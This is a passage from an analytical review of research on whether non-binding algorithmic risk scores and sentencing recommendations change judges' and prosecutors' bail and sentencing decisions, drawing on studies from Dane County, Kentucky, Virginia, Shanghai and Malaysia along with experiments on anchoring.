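Ben-Michael and colleagues tested whether the tool made decisions more accurate by counting two kinds of error. In a false positive, the commissioner requires cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. In a false negative, the commissioner gives a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime.

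Nobody can count the false positives directly, because of selective labels. But randomisation makes it possible to work out how much the tool changed them, as D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains. Apart from chance, the two groups contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Some of these people get a signature bond and do behave well, which the records show. The rest get cash bail they did not need. If the visible part is smaller in one group, the hidden part must be larger by the same amount:

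change in unnecessary cash bail = V(without the tool) − V(with the tool)

Here V is the share of all defendants who got a signature bond and behaved well. When behaving well means appearing in court, Imai and colleagues' counts give a V of 51.64% without the PSA and 51.05% with it. By this calculation the PSA increased unnecessary cash bail by about 0.6 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in either kind of error, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime.

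The calculation assumes that the printout could affect defendants' behaviour only through the bail decision, which may not be quite true. Commissioners could refer people to a pretrial office for supervision after release, but they rarely set the level. According to Greiner and colleagues, the office then used the level recommended on the printout if there was one, and its own judgement if not. The PSA could therefore change how closely the county supervised someone even if it did not change the bail. Since misconduct was about equally common in both groups, a large distortion seems unlikely.

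The PSA never decided a case alone, but its recommendation is known for every case. Some people got cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond, including 89 of the 943 in the group without the printout, and nobody knows how they would have behaved on a signature bond. The researchers therefore calculated the tool's error rate twice, first assuming that all of these people would have misbehaved and then assuming that none would. The true rate must lie between the two results.

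Even with this uncertainty, following the PSA automatically would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners imposed. The difference was especially large for non-white defendants. In the group without the printout, the PSA recommended cash bail for 36% of people, while commissioners required it for 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model in place of the commissioners, and it too did worse than they did.

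Whether this makes the commissioner better than the tool depends on how bad each error is. For missed court dates, the data favour the commissioner if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, they favour the commissioner if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as the crime. Many people would think a violent crime is more than three times as bad as an unnecessary cash bail, so this comparison gives them no reason to prefer the commissioner.

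### What an unchanged average can hide

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the final results for all 30 months of the trial, with a two-year follow-up. The printout led to modest but statistically significant changes in commissioners' decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 58% got a signature bond without the printout and 45% with it. Most of the difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19% to 30%. People with lower scores tended to get more lenient decisions when the printout was available.

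In the first year's data, such opposite shifts had already cancelled out in the overall rate of cash bail, so that rate does not show how much the PSA affected people with a score of 5.

The PSA may also have affected men and women differently. In Imai and colleagues' counts, 79% of women got a signature bond without the PSA and 84% with it, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, and with just 400 women in the data, the difference could easily be due to chance. They found no substantial effect on racial differences in the decisions.

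Advice can also make decisions more alike without changing the average. In the 2020 interim results, which cover 2,262 arrests, the type and amount of bail varied less when commissioners had the printout. Greiner and colleagues describe this effect as strong, unlike the mild shift towards the recommendations. It may be the trial's most relevant finding for decision models, whose designers usually want more consistent decisions. But less variation is not always an improvement, because a commissioner who sets the same bail for everyone with the same scores removes random variation but also stops adjusting for facts the scores leave out.

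The changes in bail had no detectable effect on what defendants did. In the full trial, 28% of the PSA group were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% of the other group. Danser and colleagues also found no significant change in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail before the case ended, or their measures of racial fairness.

Their best guesses are that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only a little more often than those with low scores, and that bail itself hardly affects behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, moving 13 of every 100 people between the two would change the behaviour of fewer than one of them. The lack of any effect on crime is therefore poor evidence that commissioners ignored the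 advice.

Before these results were available, the county memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* acknowledges that the tool did not bring the hoped-for improvements and that commissioners do not have to follow it.

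Officials can also use one part of a printout and ignore the rest. Judges who reviewed bail later in Dane County cases could see the PSA, but few looked at it. One who did, Nicholas McNamara, told the researchers that he focused on the two main scores and the record behind them. He paid little attention to the recommendation, or to the violence warning, because he did not know how the warning was calculated. The commissioners in the trial got either the whole printout or none of it, so the trial cannot show how much each part mattered to them.

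### Kentucky adds a recommendation to an existing score

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses Kentucky's 2011 bail reform as a natural experiment. The state already had a risk score and began attaching a recommendation to some of its results, so the reform comes close to isolating the effect of the recommendation.

The score, which predated the PSA there, came from 12 yes-or-no questions. For example, a pending case added 7 points and an earlier misdemeanour conviction added 2. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within a day of the booking, a court officer phoned a judge and described the case. The officer could mention the risk level but did not give the points. The judge then set bail in a few minutes.

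On 8 June 2011 a new law, House Bill 463, recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for people at high risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, even one as short as "flight risk". The questions, points and cut-offs did not change.

Suppose a man has a pending case (7 points), no verified local address (2), an earlier missed court date (2) and an earlier misdemeanour conviction (2), for a score of 13. Another man with the same answers who also has an earlier felony conviction scores 14. Judges heard no recommendation in either case until the law took effect, when they began to hear a recommendation to release the first man without money bail but still none for the second.

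Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. Before the law, judges let 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants go without money bail. The law raised that share by about 16 percentage points, or roughly half, compared with the trend for high-risk defendants, whose treatment hardly changed.

The April 2025 version of the study then estimates the recommendation's effect on people close to the cut-off. After the law, people just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than people just above it. Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 points, because judges heard "moderate" for the lower group and "high" for the higher group, and more people in the higher group had felony convictions. The increase of 6.2 points is the study's first estimate of the recommendation's effect.

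That estimate may be too high, because the law also made it compulsory to consider the risk level, which some judges had perhaps not been hearing. Albright checked this at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had used the levels in about 80% of cases. If R is the effect of the recommendation and L is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", both in percentage points, then

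R = 6.2 − 0.2 × L

The gap of 6.5 points before the law implies that L was at most 8.1 points, so R is between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Without a recommendation, 16% of people at the cut-off avoided money bail, so R is an increase of about 30 to 40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports a 50% increase for the same group, based on an earlier version of the study.

Another check looked at people with a score of zero who were arrested for a misdemeanour. They obviously posed little risk, so a judge would learn almost nothing new from hearing that they were "low risk". The share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

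The weakest part of the study is the period before the law, which lasts less than three months. This makes the 6.5-point gap imprecise, and the final estimate depends on that gap. But the results for the obviously low-risk group and for all low- and moderate-risk cases are in the same direction.

### Blame, race and the wider reform

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is public, but if she requires money bail and the person stays in jail, nobody can show that he would have behaved well.

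In a simplified form of Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when

p × b > c

where p is the chance that the person misbehaves if released, b is the blame the judge would then face, and c is the expected cost to her of his being jailed. Suppose p is 20%, b is 10 and c is 1.5. The expected blame is 2, so she requires money bail. If a recommendation lets her share the blame and b falls to 7, the expected blame is 1.4 and she releases him. Her view of the risk has not changed. As Albright told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

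There is little direct evidence that fear of blame changed judges' decisions. Albright cites New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a prosecutor faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone, and critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. These examples show that officials can worry about blame, but not that this worry influenced judges in Kentucky, who may also have respected the legislature's wishes or found it easier not to give a reason. The data are evidence against the idea that judges changed their decisions only because they had learned something new about the defendants.

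The study cannot show whether the recommendation helped Black and white defendants equally. Albright adjusts for race but does not estimate separate effects.

House Bill 463 also changed much more than bail advice. The state passed the law, which ran to about 150 pages, after its jail and prison population had grown sharply. One part required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, which changed the mix of people who reached a bail decision. Albright dropped those offences from the data to keep the cases before and after the law comparable.

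Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) studied the reform as a whole and found a large change in the kind of bail judges set but only a small increase in the number of people released. This may be partly because some people who avoided money bail under the new law would otherwise have paid it and gone home. The changes also faded over the years as judges returned to their old habits. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for different trends across the state's regions. Albright's data end two years after the law and give an average over that period, so they are compatible with a later decline.

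### How a small effect and a large one can both be true

The results from Dane County and Kentucky look further apart than they are, partly because researchers report them differently. The table presents three of them in the same way. Its last column shows the change divided by the largest change possible, the measure introduced earlier.

| | Recommended decision, without advice | With advice | Relative increase | Share of possible change |
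|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County, all recommendations | 69.9% | 75.5% | 8% | 19% |
| Kentucky, low and moderate risk | 31% | about 47% | about 50% | 23% |
| Kentucky, at the cut-off | 16% | 21–22% | 30–40% | 5–7% |

By the last measure, the Dane County printout and the Kentucky reform had similar effects. The relative increase was much bigger in Kentucky because judges there had rarely made the decision that the state now recommended. The 30 to 40% increase that Albright found at the cut-off amounts to about five or six extra lenient decisions per hundred. That estimate is for the recommendation alone, whereas the other two rows include the effect of giving judges more information.

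Kentucky's recommendations all favoured leniency, so the changes reduced the overall use of money bail instead of offsetting each other as they did in Dane County.

Each place had chosen its own cut-off. About 90% of Kentucky's defendants counted as low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only about a third of all defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. The actual one covered all scores below 14, so the legislature was asking judges to change their practice. Dane County's commissioners already gave signature bonds in about three quarters of cases, so they had less room to become more lenient.

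The hearings also differed. Kentucky's judges set bail over the phone, without seeing the defendant and before any prosecutor had reviewed the case. In Dane County, the defendant and lawyers for both sides were in the room. A recommendation probably influences judges more when they have little other information, but neither study tested this.

### Are the effects "at most modest"?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in a 2026 review that AI decision aids have so far had "at most modest" effects on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. Their conclusion about bail relies heavily on the Dane County trial, which is reasonable because it is the only randomised trial they found in a working court. They also cite a laboratory study in which people who saw algorithmic advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases.

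They also cite a review of 22 observational studies in which risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration to 0.63 times their previous level. They call this reduction small, but it would lower a 50% incarceration rate to 39%, which is not clearly modest. The better reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

The review's "at most" is hard to defend given Albright's study, which it does not discuss. A rise in release without money bail from 31% to about 47% is a big change for a state's courts, even if part of it came from judges hearing the risk level more often. "Modest" fairly describes the result in Dane County and the five or six extra lenient decisions per hundred at Kentucky's cut-off.

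The conclusion about over-reliance is better supported. After the reform, Kentucky's judges still required money bail from about half of the people for whom the state recommended release without it, so they were clearly not following the recommendation automatically. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite evidence from Virginia that the influence of advice on sentencing declined over time, and Stevenson found the same pattern for bail in Kentucky.

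Judges can lose some independence without relying too much on a tool. Among people with a score of zero who were arrested for a misdemeanour, about 15% avoided money bail because of the reform, although their judges had learned almost nothing new about them. Those decisions may well have been better than the ones they replaced, but the judges would not have made them without the recommendation.

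## Does advice change charging and sentencing decisions?

Advice probably changes some sentences, but the evidence is weaker than it is for bail, and there is almost no evidence about charging. In China and Malaysia, where officials use decision models, researchers have counted how often officials agree with the models, but don't know what the officials would have decided without them. American federal courts ran a randomised study of sentencing statistics, but no results appear to be public. The best causal evidence comes from Virginia, where a risk score led judges to be more lenient with low-scoring people and harsher with high-scoring ones, so about as many people were locked up as before.

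### Prosecutors' recommendations in Shanghai

In Shanghai, prosecutors can consult the 206 system's predicted sentence before they recommend a sentence to the judge. Using data from the city's prosecution service, Wu and Lin found that judges accepted 75.8% of the recommendations prosecutors made with the system's support and 65.6% of those made without it. Cases in which prosecutors used the system also took 23% less time.

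The cases with and without the system may not have been comparable. Wu and Lin's summary of their study does not give the number of cases or explain why prosecutors used the system in some and not others. Suppose prosecutors use it mostly in simple cases, and judges accept 80% of recommendations in simple cases and 50% in complex ones, with or without the system. If 86% of the cases with the system are simple, and 52% of those without it, the acceptance rates will be exactly 75.8% and 65.6%, even though the system has no effect. Simple cases also finish sooner, which could explain some of the time saved.

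Even if the system did raise the acceptance rate, the recommendations may not have become better, because a model of past verdicts may only help prosecutors guess what the judge will do. Suppose judges usually give 18 months for a certain theft, and a prosecutor would have asked for 24. The system predicts 18, so she recommends 18, and the judge imposes it. He has accepted a recommendation he would otherwise have rejected, but he has given the same sentence he would have given without the system.

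Judges may also be deferring to the system, since they see its recommendations too. A judge who would have chosen 15 months may hesitate to reject 18 when both the prosecutor and the system recommend it. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by checking whether sentences in similar cases change. Sentences should stay the same if prosecutors are only imitating judges, but move towards the system's predictions if judges are deferring. To show that the recommendations had improved, researchers would need a standard other than judges' agreement, such as how often higher courts change the sentences on appeal.

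The fieldwork is better evidence that the system influences prosecutors. Wu and Lin report that prosecutors who saw its figure first found it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts might have justified a different sentence. They attribute this to anchoring, in which a number seen beforehand pulls a later numerical judgement towards it. In the full article, *Access to technology, access to justice* (2025), they write more cautiously that the system "may inadvertently strengthen anchoring effects". The fieldwork cannot show how many recommendations the system changed. But judges accept about three quarters of the recommendations made with it, so anything that sways the prosecutor will often affect the sentence too.

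### Departures from the suggestion in Malaysia

Malaysian judges departed from their model's sentencing recommendations more often than they followed them, at least at first. According to BusinessLIVE's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia*, the Khazanah Research Institute found that judges in Sabah and Sarawak followed the recommendation in a third of cases, all of which involved drug possession or rape. Some judges chose a lower sentence because of mitigating factors, while others chose a higher one because they thought the recommended sentence would not deter people.

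This is an agreement rate, and it can understate the system's influence. A bail recommendation has two options, but a sentence can be any number of months, so a judge can depart from the suggested sentence and still have moved towards it. In the *Denis* case described earlier, the magistrate imposed 12 months instead of the suggested 10. The agreement rate counts this as a departure whether he would have imposed 12 months anyway, in which case the suggestion had no effect, or 18, in which case it took six months off the sentence.

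The rate at which magistrates agree with the system can overstate its influence, since a magistrate who shares the local habits will sometimes reach the same figure without help. The courts could find out how often this happens by running the system on cases that were decided before it was introduced and that its developers had not used for training.

The appeals do not show whether the recommendations changed the sentences. In *Denis*, the High Court reduced the sentence without explanation, so it is unclear whether the suggestion influenced its decision. In the 2025 *Sukerdi* case, the offender argued that the 10 months the system had recommended were excessive. According to the Blavatnik School, the High Court answered that the magistrate had applied the right principles and considered everything relevant. That answer does not show that the magistrate would have chosen 10 months on his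 own, though it may be a good reason to uphold the sentence.

Reported cases are also a poor sample of what magistrates do, because a departure from the suggestion needs explaining, while adopting it in a routine case may leave little record. Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer, appealed after a judge in Sabah followed the system in a minor drug case, but he told BusinessLIVE that many lawyers would not challenge such a sentence. "The AI acts like a senior judge," he said, and he feared that young magistrates would accept its suggestions without question. Most sentences in the early count differed from the suggestion, which is some evidence against that fear.

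### A randomised study of federal sentencing statistics

The American study of Judiciary Sentencing Information (JSIN), the statistics platform for federal judges, has a much stronger design. U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Studies Use of Online Tool in Presentence Reports* (2023) describes how the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research arm, selected districts from the country's 94 and randomly assigned them to a pilot or control group. From 27 March 2023, probation officers in 31 pilot districts included JSIN figures in the presentence report, which gives the judge background on the offender. Officers in the control districts left the figures out. The study was to last two years.

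The Center planned to compare sentencing outcomes and to survey and interview some of the judges, probation officers and lawyers. As of early December 2026, about 20 months after the pilot was due to end, no results appear to be public.

When the results appear, they will show the effect of putting the figures in the report. This may be smaller than the effect of seeing the figures, because judges and lawyers in the control districts could still use JSIN. If seeing the figures shortens sentences by two months on average, and judges in the control districts look them up in 40% of cases, average sentences in the two groups of districts will differ by only 1.2 months.

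An average over all offences could also hide an effect, because JSIN's figures may raise sentences for some offences and lower them for others. In the tax example described earlier, leaving out probation raised JSIN's median. If judges are drawn towards the number they see, similar tax offenders should get longer sentences in the pilot districts than in the control districts. Researchers would need to check whether sentences moved closer to the displayed figures, as well as whether they became longer or shorter overall.

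### Virginia's risk score

The best published evidence on sentencing concerns a risk score, so it shows how judges respond to a forecast rather than to their colleagues' past sentences. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a tool that Virginia introduced statewide in July 2002. The state had abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders, and it wanted to free prison beds by diverting the lowest-risk 25% of nonviolent offenders.

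The tool covers people convicted of drug, fraud or larceny offences who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's guidelines recommend jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points on a worksheet designed to predict a new felony conviction within three years and, if the total is below a cut-off, ticks "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. The alternative is probation or another penalty without incarceration or, for people facing prison, a shorter term in jail.

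Virginia's judges must give a written reason for any sentence outside the guidelines. If the box recommending an alternative punishment was ticked, both that punishment and the original range fell within the guidelines, so judges could follow or ignore the recommendation without giving a reason. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for an override.

The recommendation clearly influenced some sentences. Stevenson and Doleac first compared people just below the cut-off with people just above it, who were very similar except for the recommendation. In their 2019 working paper, those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison. The 2023 *Online Appendix* to the published study reports a difference of about 1.75 months in sentence length, against an average of 10.7 months.

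Even so, judges diverted only 44% of the people with a tick. The rate ranged from around 20% for the strictest judges to almost 70% for the most lenient, according to a 2018 brief by Stevenson and Doleac. Garrett and Monahan also describe judges' use of risk assessment as highly variable in *Judging Risk*. In a statewide survey cited in the working paper, half of Virginia's judges always or almost always considered the score, while 38% relied mainly on their own experience.

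### Why the total did not fall

To estimate the tool's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after July 2002, using defendants the tool did not cover to account for other changes over that period. In the 2023 appendix, incarceration among eligible people rose by an estimated 1 percentage point, sentences by about 4%, and new felony convictions within three years by 0.8 percentage points. None of these changes was statistically significant, so the study found no clear evidence that the tool achieved the legislature's aim of having fewer nonviolent offenders behind bars.

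As in Dane County, opposite changes may have cancelled out. This would happen if judges also reacted to a missing recommendation. Suppose 100 people are eligible for the tool, 50 on each side of the cut-off. Before the tool, judges divert 20 of the low scorers and 13 of the high scorers. Afterwards, they divert 22 of the low scorers, whose boxes are ticked, but only 11 of the high scorers, because they treat an empty box as a bad sign. The total is 33 both times, although at least four decisions have changed.

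After Virginia introduced the tool, sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest, according to the working paper. This suggests that judges also used the state's recommendation for leniency as a reason to be harsher with other defendants.

A separate risk score for sex offenders had the opposite purpose and could only raise the upper end of the guideline range, by 50%, 100% or 300% depending on the score. People just above the first cut-off got sentences about 34% longer than people just below it. Yet average sentences for rape fell by about 24% after the score was introduced, apparently because judges became more lenient with low scorers. Stevenson and Doleac think the score gave judges political cover for leniency, as several judges had told them. Albright offers a similar explanation for Kentucky,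 where a recommendation may have let judges share the blame for a lenient decision. The result for rape rests on few cases, since sex offenders made up only 3% of the sample.

### A fading influence

The nonviolent score influenced judges most when it was new. For the working paper, Stevenson and Doleac repeated their comparison at the cut-off for each later two-year period. The gap in sentence length had shrunk by the second period and was indistinguishable from zero in most of the later ones. Judges also diverted a smaller share of the people with a tick, 35–40% in the later years compared with 45–50% in the early ones. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) likewise describes the published study as showing that judges used the tool at first and relied on it less later.

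Training and novelty may have drawn judges' attention to the tool at first. Judges who gradually stopped using it may also have had good reason, if they found that it gave them little information. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, the score would rank the reoffender as riskier only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A far more flexible model that the researchers built reached only 59%.

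Judges may ignore a risk score from the beginning. Pennsylvania introduced one for sentencing in 2020, and *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), which draws on interviews with 23 judges and other officials, finds that judges there overwhelmingly ignored it. Interviews cannot rule out an influence that the judges did not notice or did not want to admit. Still, Virginia's early years are probably not a good guide to a tool's effect in every court, or even in the same court ten years later.

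### Leniency towards the young

Many of the departures in Virginia favored young defendants. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more earlier adult incarcerations added only 9. Young people reoffend more, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. In the working paper, judges diverted defendants under 23 about 6 to 7 percentage points more often than older defendants with the same score and the same guideline sentence.

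The tool still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by about 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In the appendix's simulations, the relative increase would have been between about 8 and 16 points if judges had followed the tool strictly, depending on the definition of strict adherence.

Strict adherence would also have had the benefit of reducing incarceration. In a simulation where every low scorer avoided jail and prison and everyone else's sentence stayed the same, incarceration among eligible people fell by about 19 percentage points. Judges gave up this reduction partly because they had aims that the score did not include.

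A decision model fitted to Virginia's earlier sentences would have learned the judges' leniency towards young people and recommended it, so its advice would have conflicted less with the judges' own views.

### A more favourable study of the same tool

Yi-Jen Ho of Tulane University examined more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia and reached more encouraging conclusions about incarceration and reoffending, according to the university's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024). The AI recommendations raised low-risk offenders' likelihood of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Jail terms for people with a recommendation were nearly a month shorter on average.

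The tool that the university calls "AI software" is almost certainly the worksheet that Stevenson and Doleac studied, or a later version of it. The state, the three types of offence and the advice about alternative punishment all match. Virginia revised the worksheet in 2013, and the university does not say which version Ho's cases involved.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they cover different groups. Ho reports what happened to low-risk people who received a recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac's estimate of almost no change covers everyone eligible, including people who did not receive one. In the example of 100 defendants, judges with the tool divert 22 low scorers instead of 20, but they also divert two fewer high scorers, so the total does not change. Stevenson and Doleac also found that the recommendation helped people just below the cut-off.

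Comparing people with and without a recommendation can exaggerate its effect, because judges were probably more lenient with low-risk people before the tool existed. The university's account does not explain how Ho dealt with this. Stevenson and Doleac's comparison at the cut-off is more convincing because the people compared have nearly the same score.

The studies are harder to reconcile on reoffending. Tulane University reports a reoffending rate of about 14% when the judge followed a recommendation for an alternative punishment, and about 26% when the judge incarcerated the person instead. Ho concludes that following the tool reduces reoffending. But judges may have incarcerated people who seemed more dangerous because of factors the worksheet left out, and those people might have reoffended more under any sentence. In Stevenson and Doleac's working paper, people just above the cut-off,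 who were more likely to be incarcerated, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing. Some of them spent part of those three years in jail, which would account for at least some of the difference.

Both studies found racial disparity in how judges used the tool. Ho found that judges were more likely to deny Black defendants the recommended alternative. Black defendants received 6% fewer alternative punishments than similar white defendants, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. In a revised abstract of their study, Stevenson and Doleac report that judges followed recommendations for leniency more often for white defendants, but that Virginia's sentencing was already unequal and the tool did not change the overall gap. They tested the tool's effect on the gap, while Ho's figures only describe the gap when judges were using the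 tool.

The statewide average may hide a change in some courts. In the working paper, the racial gap in incarceration grew by about 4 points among the judges who seemed to respond most to the score. The estimate is uncertain, but it suggests that a tool could look harmless only because judges mostly ignore it.

### The missing evidence on charging

None of these studies measured whether advice changes a prosecutor's decision to charge someone. The Shanghai figures cover the sentences prosecutors recommend after deciding to prosecute. The American checklist described earlier was only a proposal, and nobody has reported how prosecutors decide when they use it. The planned trial in Zacatecas would measure how quickly cases are finished. The Blavatnik School found no reports of prosecutors in Malaysia using AI as of July 2026.

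Prosecutors in Virginia could change whether the risk score applied to a defendant by choosing a different charge. Stevenson and Doleac therefore tested indirectly whether the score affected charging, by looking for a change in the number of eligible cases, which averaged about 148 a week. They estimated that this weekly number fell by one relative to other cases, with a margin of error of about 25 in either direction. They found no sign that prosecutors had changed their charging, though they could have missed a moderate shift.

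Prosecutors probably influenced how much the score affected sentences. Almost nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and the score was available while the lawyers negotiated. Some of the effect at the cut-off may therefore come from terms that prosecutors agreed to and judges only approved. Prosecutors could also keep the score out of a case. Only about 70% of the people who seemed eligible had a score, and staff at the state's sentencing commission said that officials were less likely to complete the worksheet when a plea agreement already fixed the sentence.

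## Why can advice that binds nobody still steer a decision?

A judge who is free to ignore a recommendation may still decide differently because of it. She may learn something from it or start from the number it gives. It may also change the consequences she would face for a mistake, or how much work it takes to depart from it. Experiments on judges and lawyers show that even a meaningless number can influence a sentence, but those numbers did not come from statistical models. The evidence on the effects of consequences and extra work is more limited.

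### Learning from advice

Following advice can be rational. Suppose a judge detains people if she thinks they are more than 25% likely to miss court. She puts one defendant's chance at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. A risk-scoring tool then recommends detaining him. She knows that the tool recommends detention twice as often for people who go on to miss court as for people who don't. The recommendation therefore doubles her odds to 2 to 4, a 33% chance, so she detains him.

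This reasoning is sound only if the recommendation contains information she had not considered. If she reached 20% by reading the defendant's criminal record, and the score comes from the same record, she has counted the record twice. The tool may weigh the record better than she does, but then she should replace her own reading with the tool's rather than add the two.

If a judge would give a burglar 24 months and a model of past sentencing decisions predicts 18, she learns that her idea of the usual sentence was too high. That is a good reason to shorten the sentence if she wants to be consistent with her colleagues, but a weaker reason to think that this burglar deserves 18 months, because her colleagues never heard his case.

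### Numbers that carry no information

Psychologists separate anchoring from learning by using numbers that carry no useful information. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack gave German legal professionals a fictitious case and a random sentencing demand. As Englich describes in *Blind or Biased?* (2006), judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation and were clearly told that the number was random. Those who saw the higher demand gave higher sentences.

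In another experiment, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give three or nine. Those who threw nine gave higher sentences, although 79% of the lawyers said afterwards that the number was irrelevant to their decision. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, describe the dice throwers as judges, which does not match Englich's account. They also object, fairly, that people may not have taken the study seriously because the task was so strange.

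Experienced judges were influenced as much as inexperienced ones but felt more certain of their sentences, and Englich found no correlation between certainty and bias. A judge's sincere statement that she ignored a recommendation is therefore weak evidence that she ignored it.

More ordinary numbers have similar effects. In an earlier experiment that Rachlinski and colleagues describe, administrative law judges set compensation for a woman whose boss had racially abused and then fired her. She mentioned having seen a similar case on a television court show. The median award was $6,250 when she gave no figure and $50,000 when she said the person on television had received $415,300. In another of their experiments, judges gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years.

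Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues combined 29 such studies, with 8,549 participants, in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), which Palo Alto University summarises. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group, or about three and a half months if sentences for a crime have a standard deviation of 6 months. It was 0.91 standard deviations in studies without a control group, which usually compare a high number with a low one. The researchers found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with weak results may have gone unpublished, so the true effects are probably smaller.

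None of this shows how strongly a model's prediction would influence a judge. The prediction could have more effect than a dice throw, because the judge has reason to take it seriously. It could also have less, because a real case contains other numbers, such as the guideline range and the prosecutor's demand, and Bystranowski and colleagues found that several prominent numbers together seem to limit anchoring. They also suggest giving decision-makers the average award in similar cases as a helpful anchor, which is close to what a decision model displays.

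The closest evidence from real sentencing comes from Maryland, where officials made mistakes on the forms used to calculate recommended sentences. According to a study cited by Rachlinski and colleagues, the erroneous recommendations influenced the sentences judges imposed. The judges presumably did not know about the mistakes, so they may have been sensibly trusting a form that was usually reliable.

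### How anchoring might work

Researchers disagree about why anchoring happens. Englich and her colleagues think that considering a high sentence brings to mind the facts that would justify it. In their experiment, people who had rolled a high number on dice were quicker to classify incriminating words. If they are right, rereading the file is a poor safeguard, because a Malaysian magistrate who consults the sentencing system and then looks at the facts again would notice mainly those that fit its suggestion.

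FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas* lists a 2019 paper by Harris and colleagues that reports failures to replicate one of this theory's key results. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring* records a failed attempt to reproduce the claim, which Englich used to support the theory, that numbers influence people even when shown too briefly to notice. The sentencing experiments do not depend on either result.

Another theory is that an anchor changes only how people translate an impression into a number. Rachlinski and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guessed a lower weight for a giraffe if they had just guessed the weight of a raccoon. Their guesses of the giraffe's height did not change, so they were not imagining a smaller giraffe. Similarly, a judge who sees a low prediction could choose a shorter sentence for a theft while still thinking it just as serious, so she would have no sense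 of having changed her mind.

### Trusting a machine too much, or ignoring it

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without properly weighing other information, is a separate worry. It applies to a recommendation such as "detain" as much as to a numerical score. There is some laboratory evidence for it. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) cite experiments in which algorithmic advice led people to choose plainly inferior options, and two studies in which people followed such advice more closely if they saw it before forming their own view.

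A judge may rely on a tool without trusting it. According to Techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), the researcher Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four American criminal courts and watched 50 hours of bail hearings. The judges said they used risk scores to get through lower-stakes cases quickly, even when they doubted the scores' legitimacy. They were wary of low scores for people accused of sexual assault or violence against a partner. How much they relied on the scores seems to have depended on the stakes and the time saved. Interviews cannot measure how many decisions the scores changed.

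Other judges openly reject risk scores. One Virginia judge reported paying very little attention to the state's worksheet, telling Garrett and Monahan, "I also don't go to psychics." Psychologists call such reluctance algorithm aversion and usually attribute it to a lack of confidence in algorithms.

Fieldwork in Pennsylvania suggests that judges can ignore advice simply because it tells them too little. Dasha Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties for *Ghosting the Machine*, and found that most wanted more data when sentencing but ignored the state's new risk tool because it gave them so little. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had stopped the tool from displaying the risk score. For people at low or high risk, judges saw only the words "Additional Information", a prompt to order a background report on the offender. For everyone else, they saw "NA".

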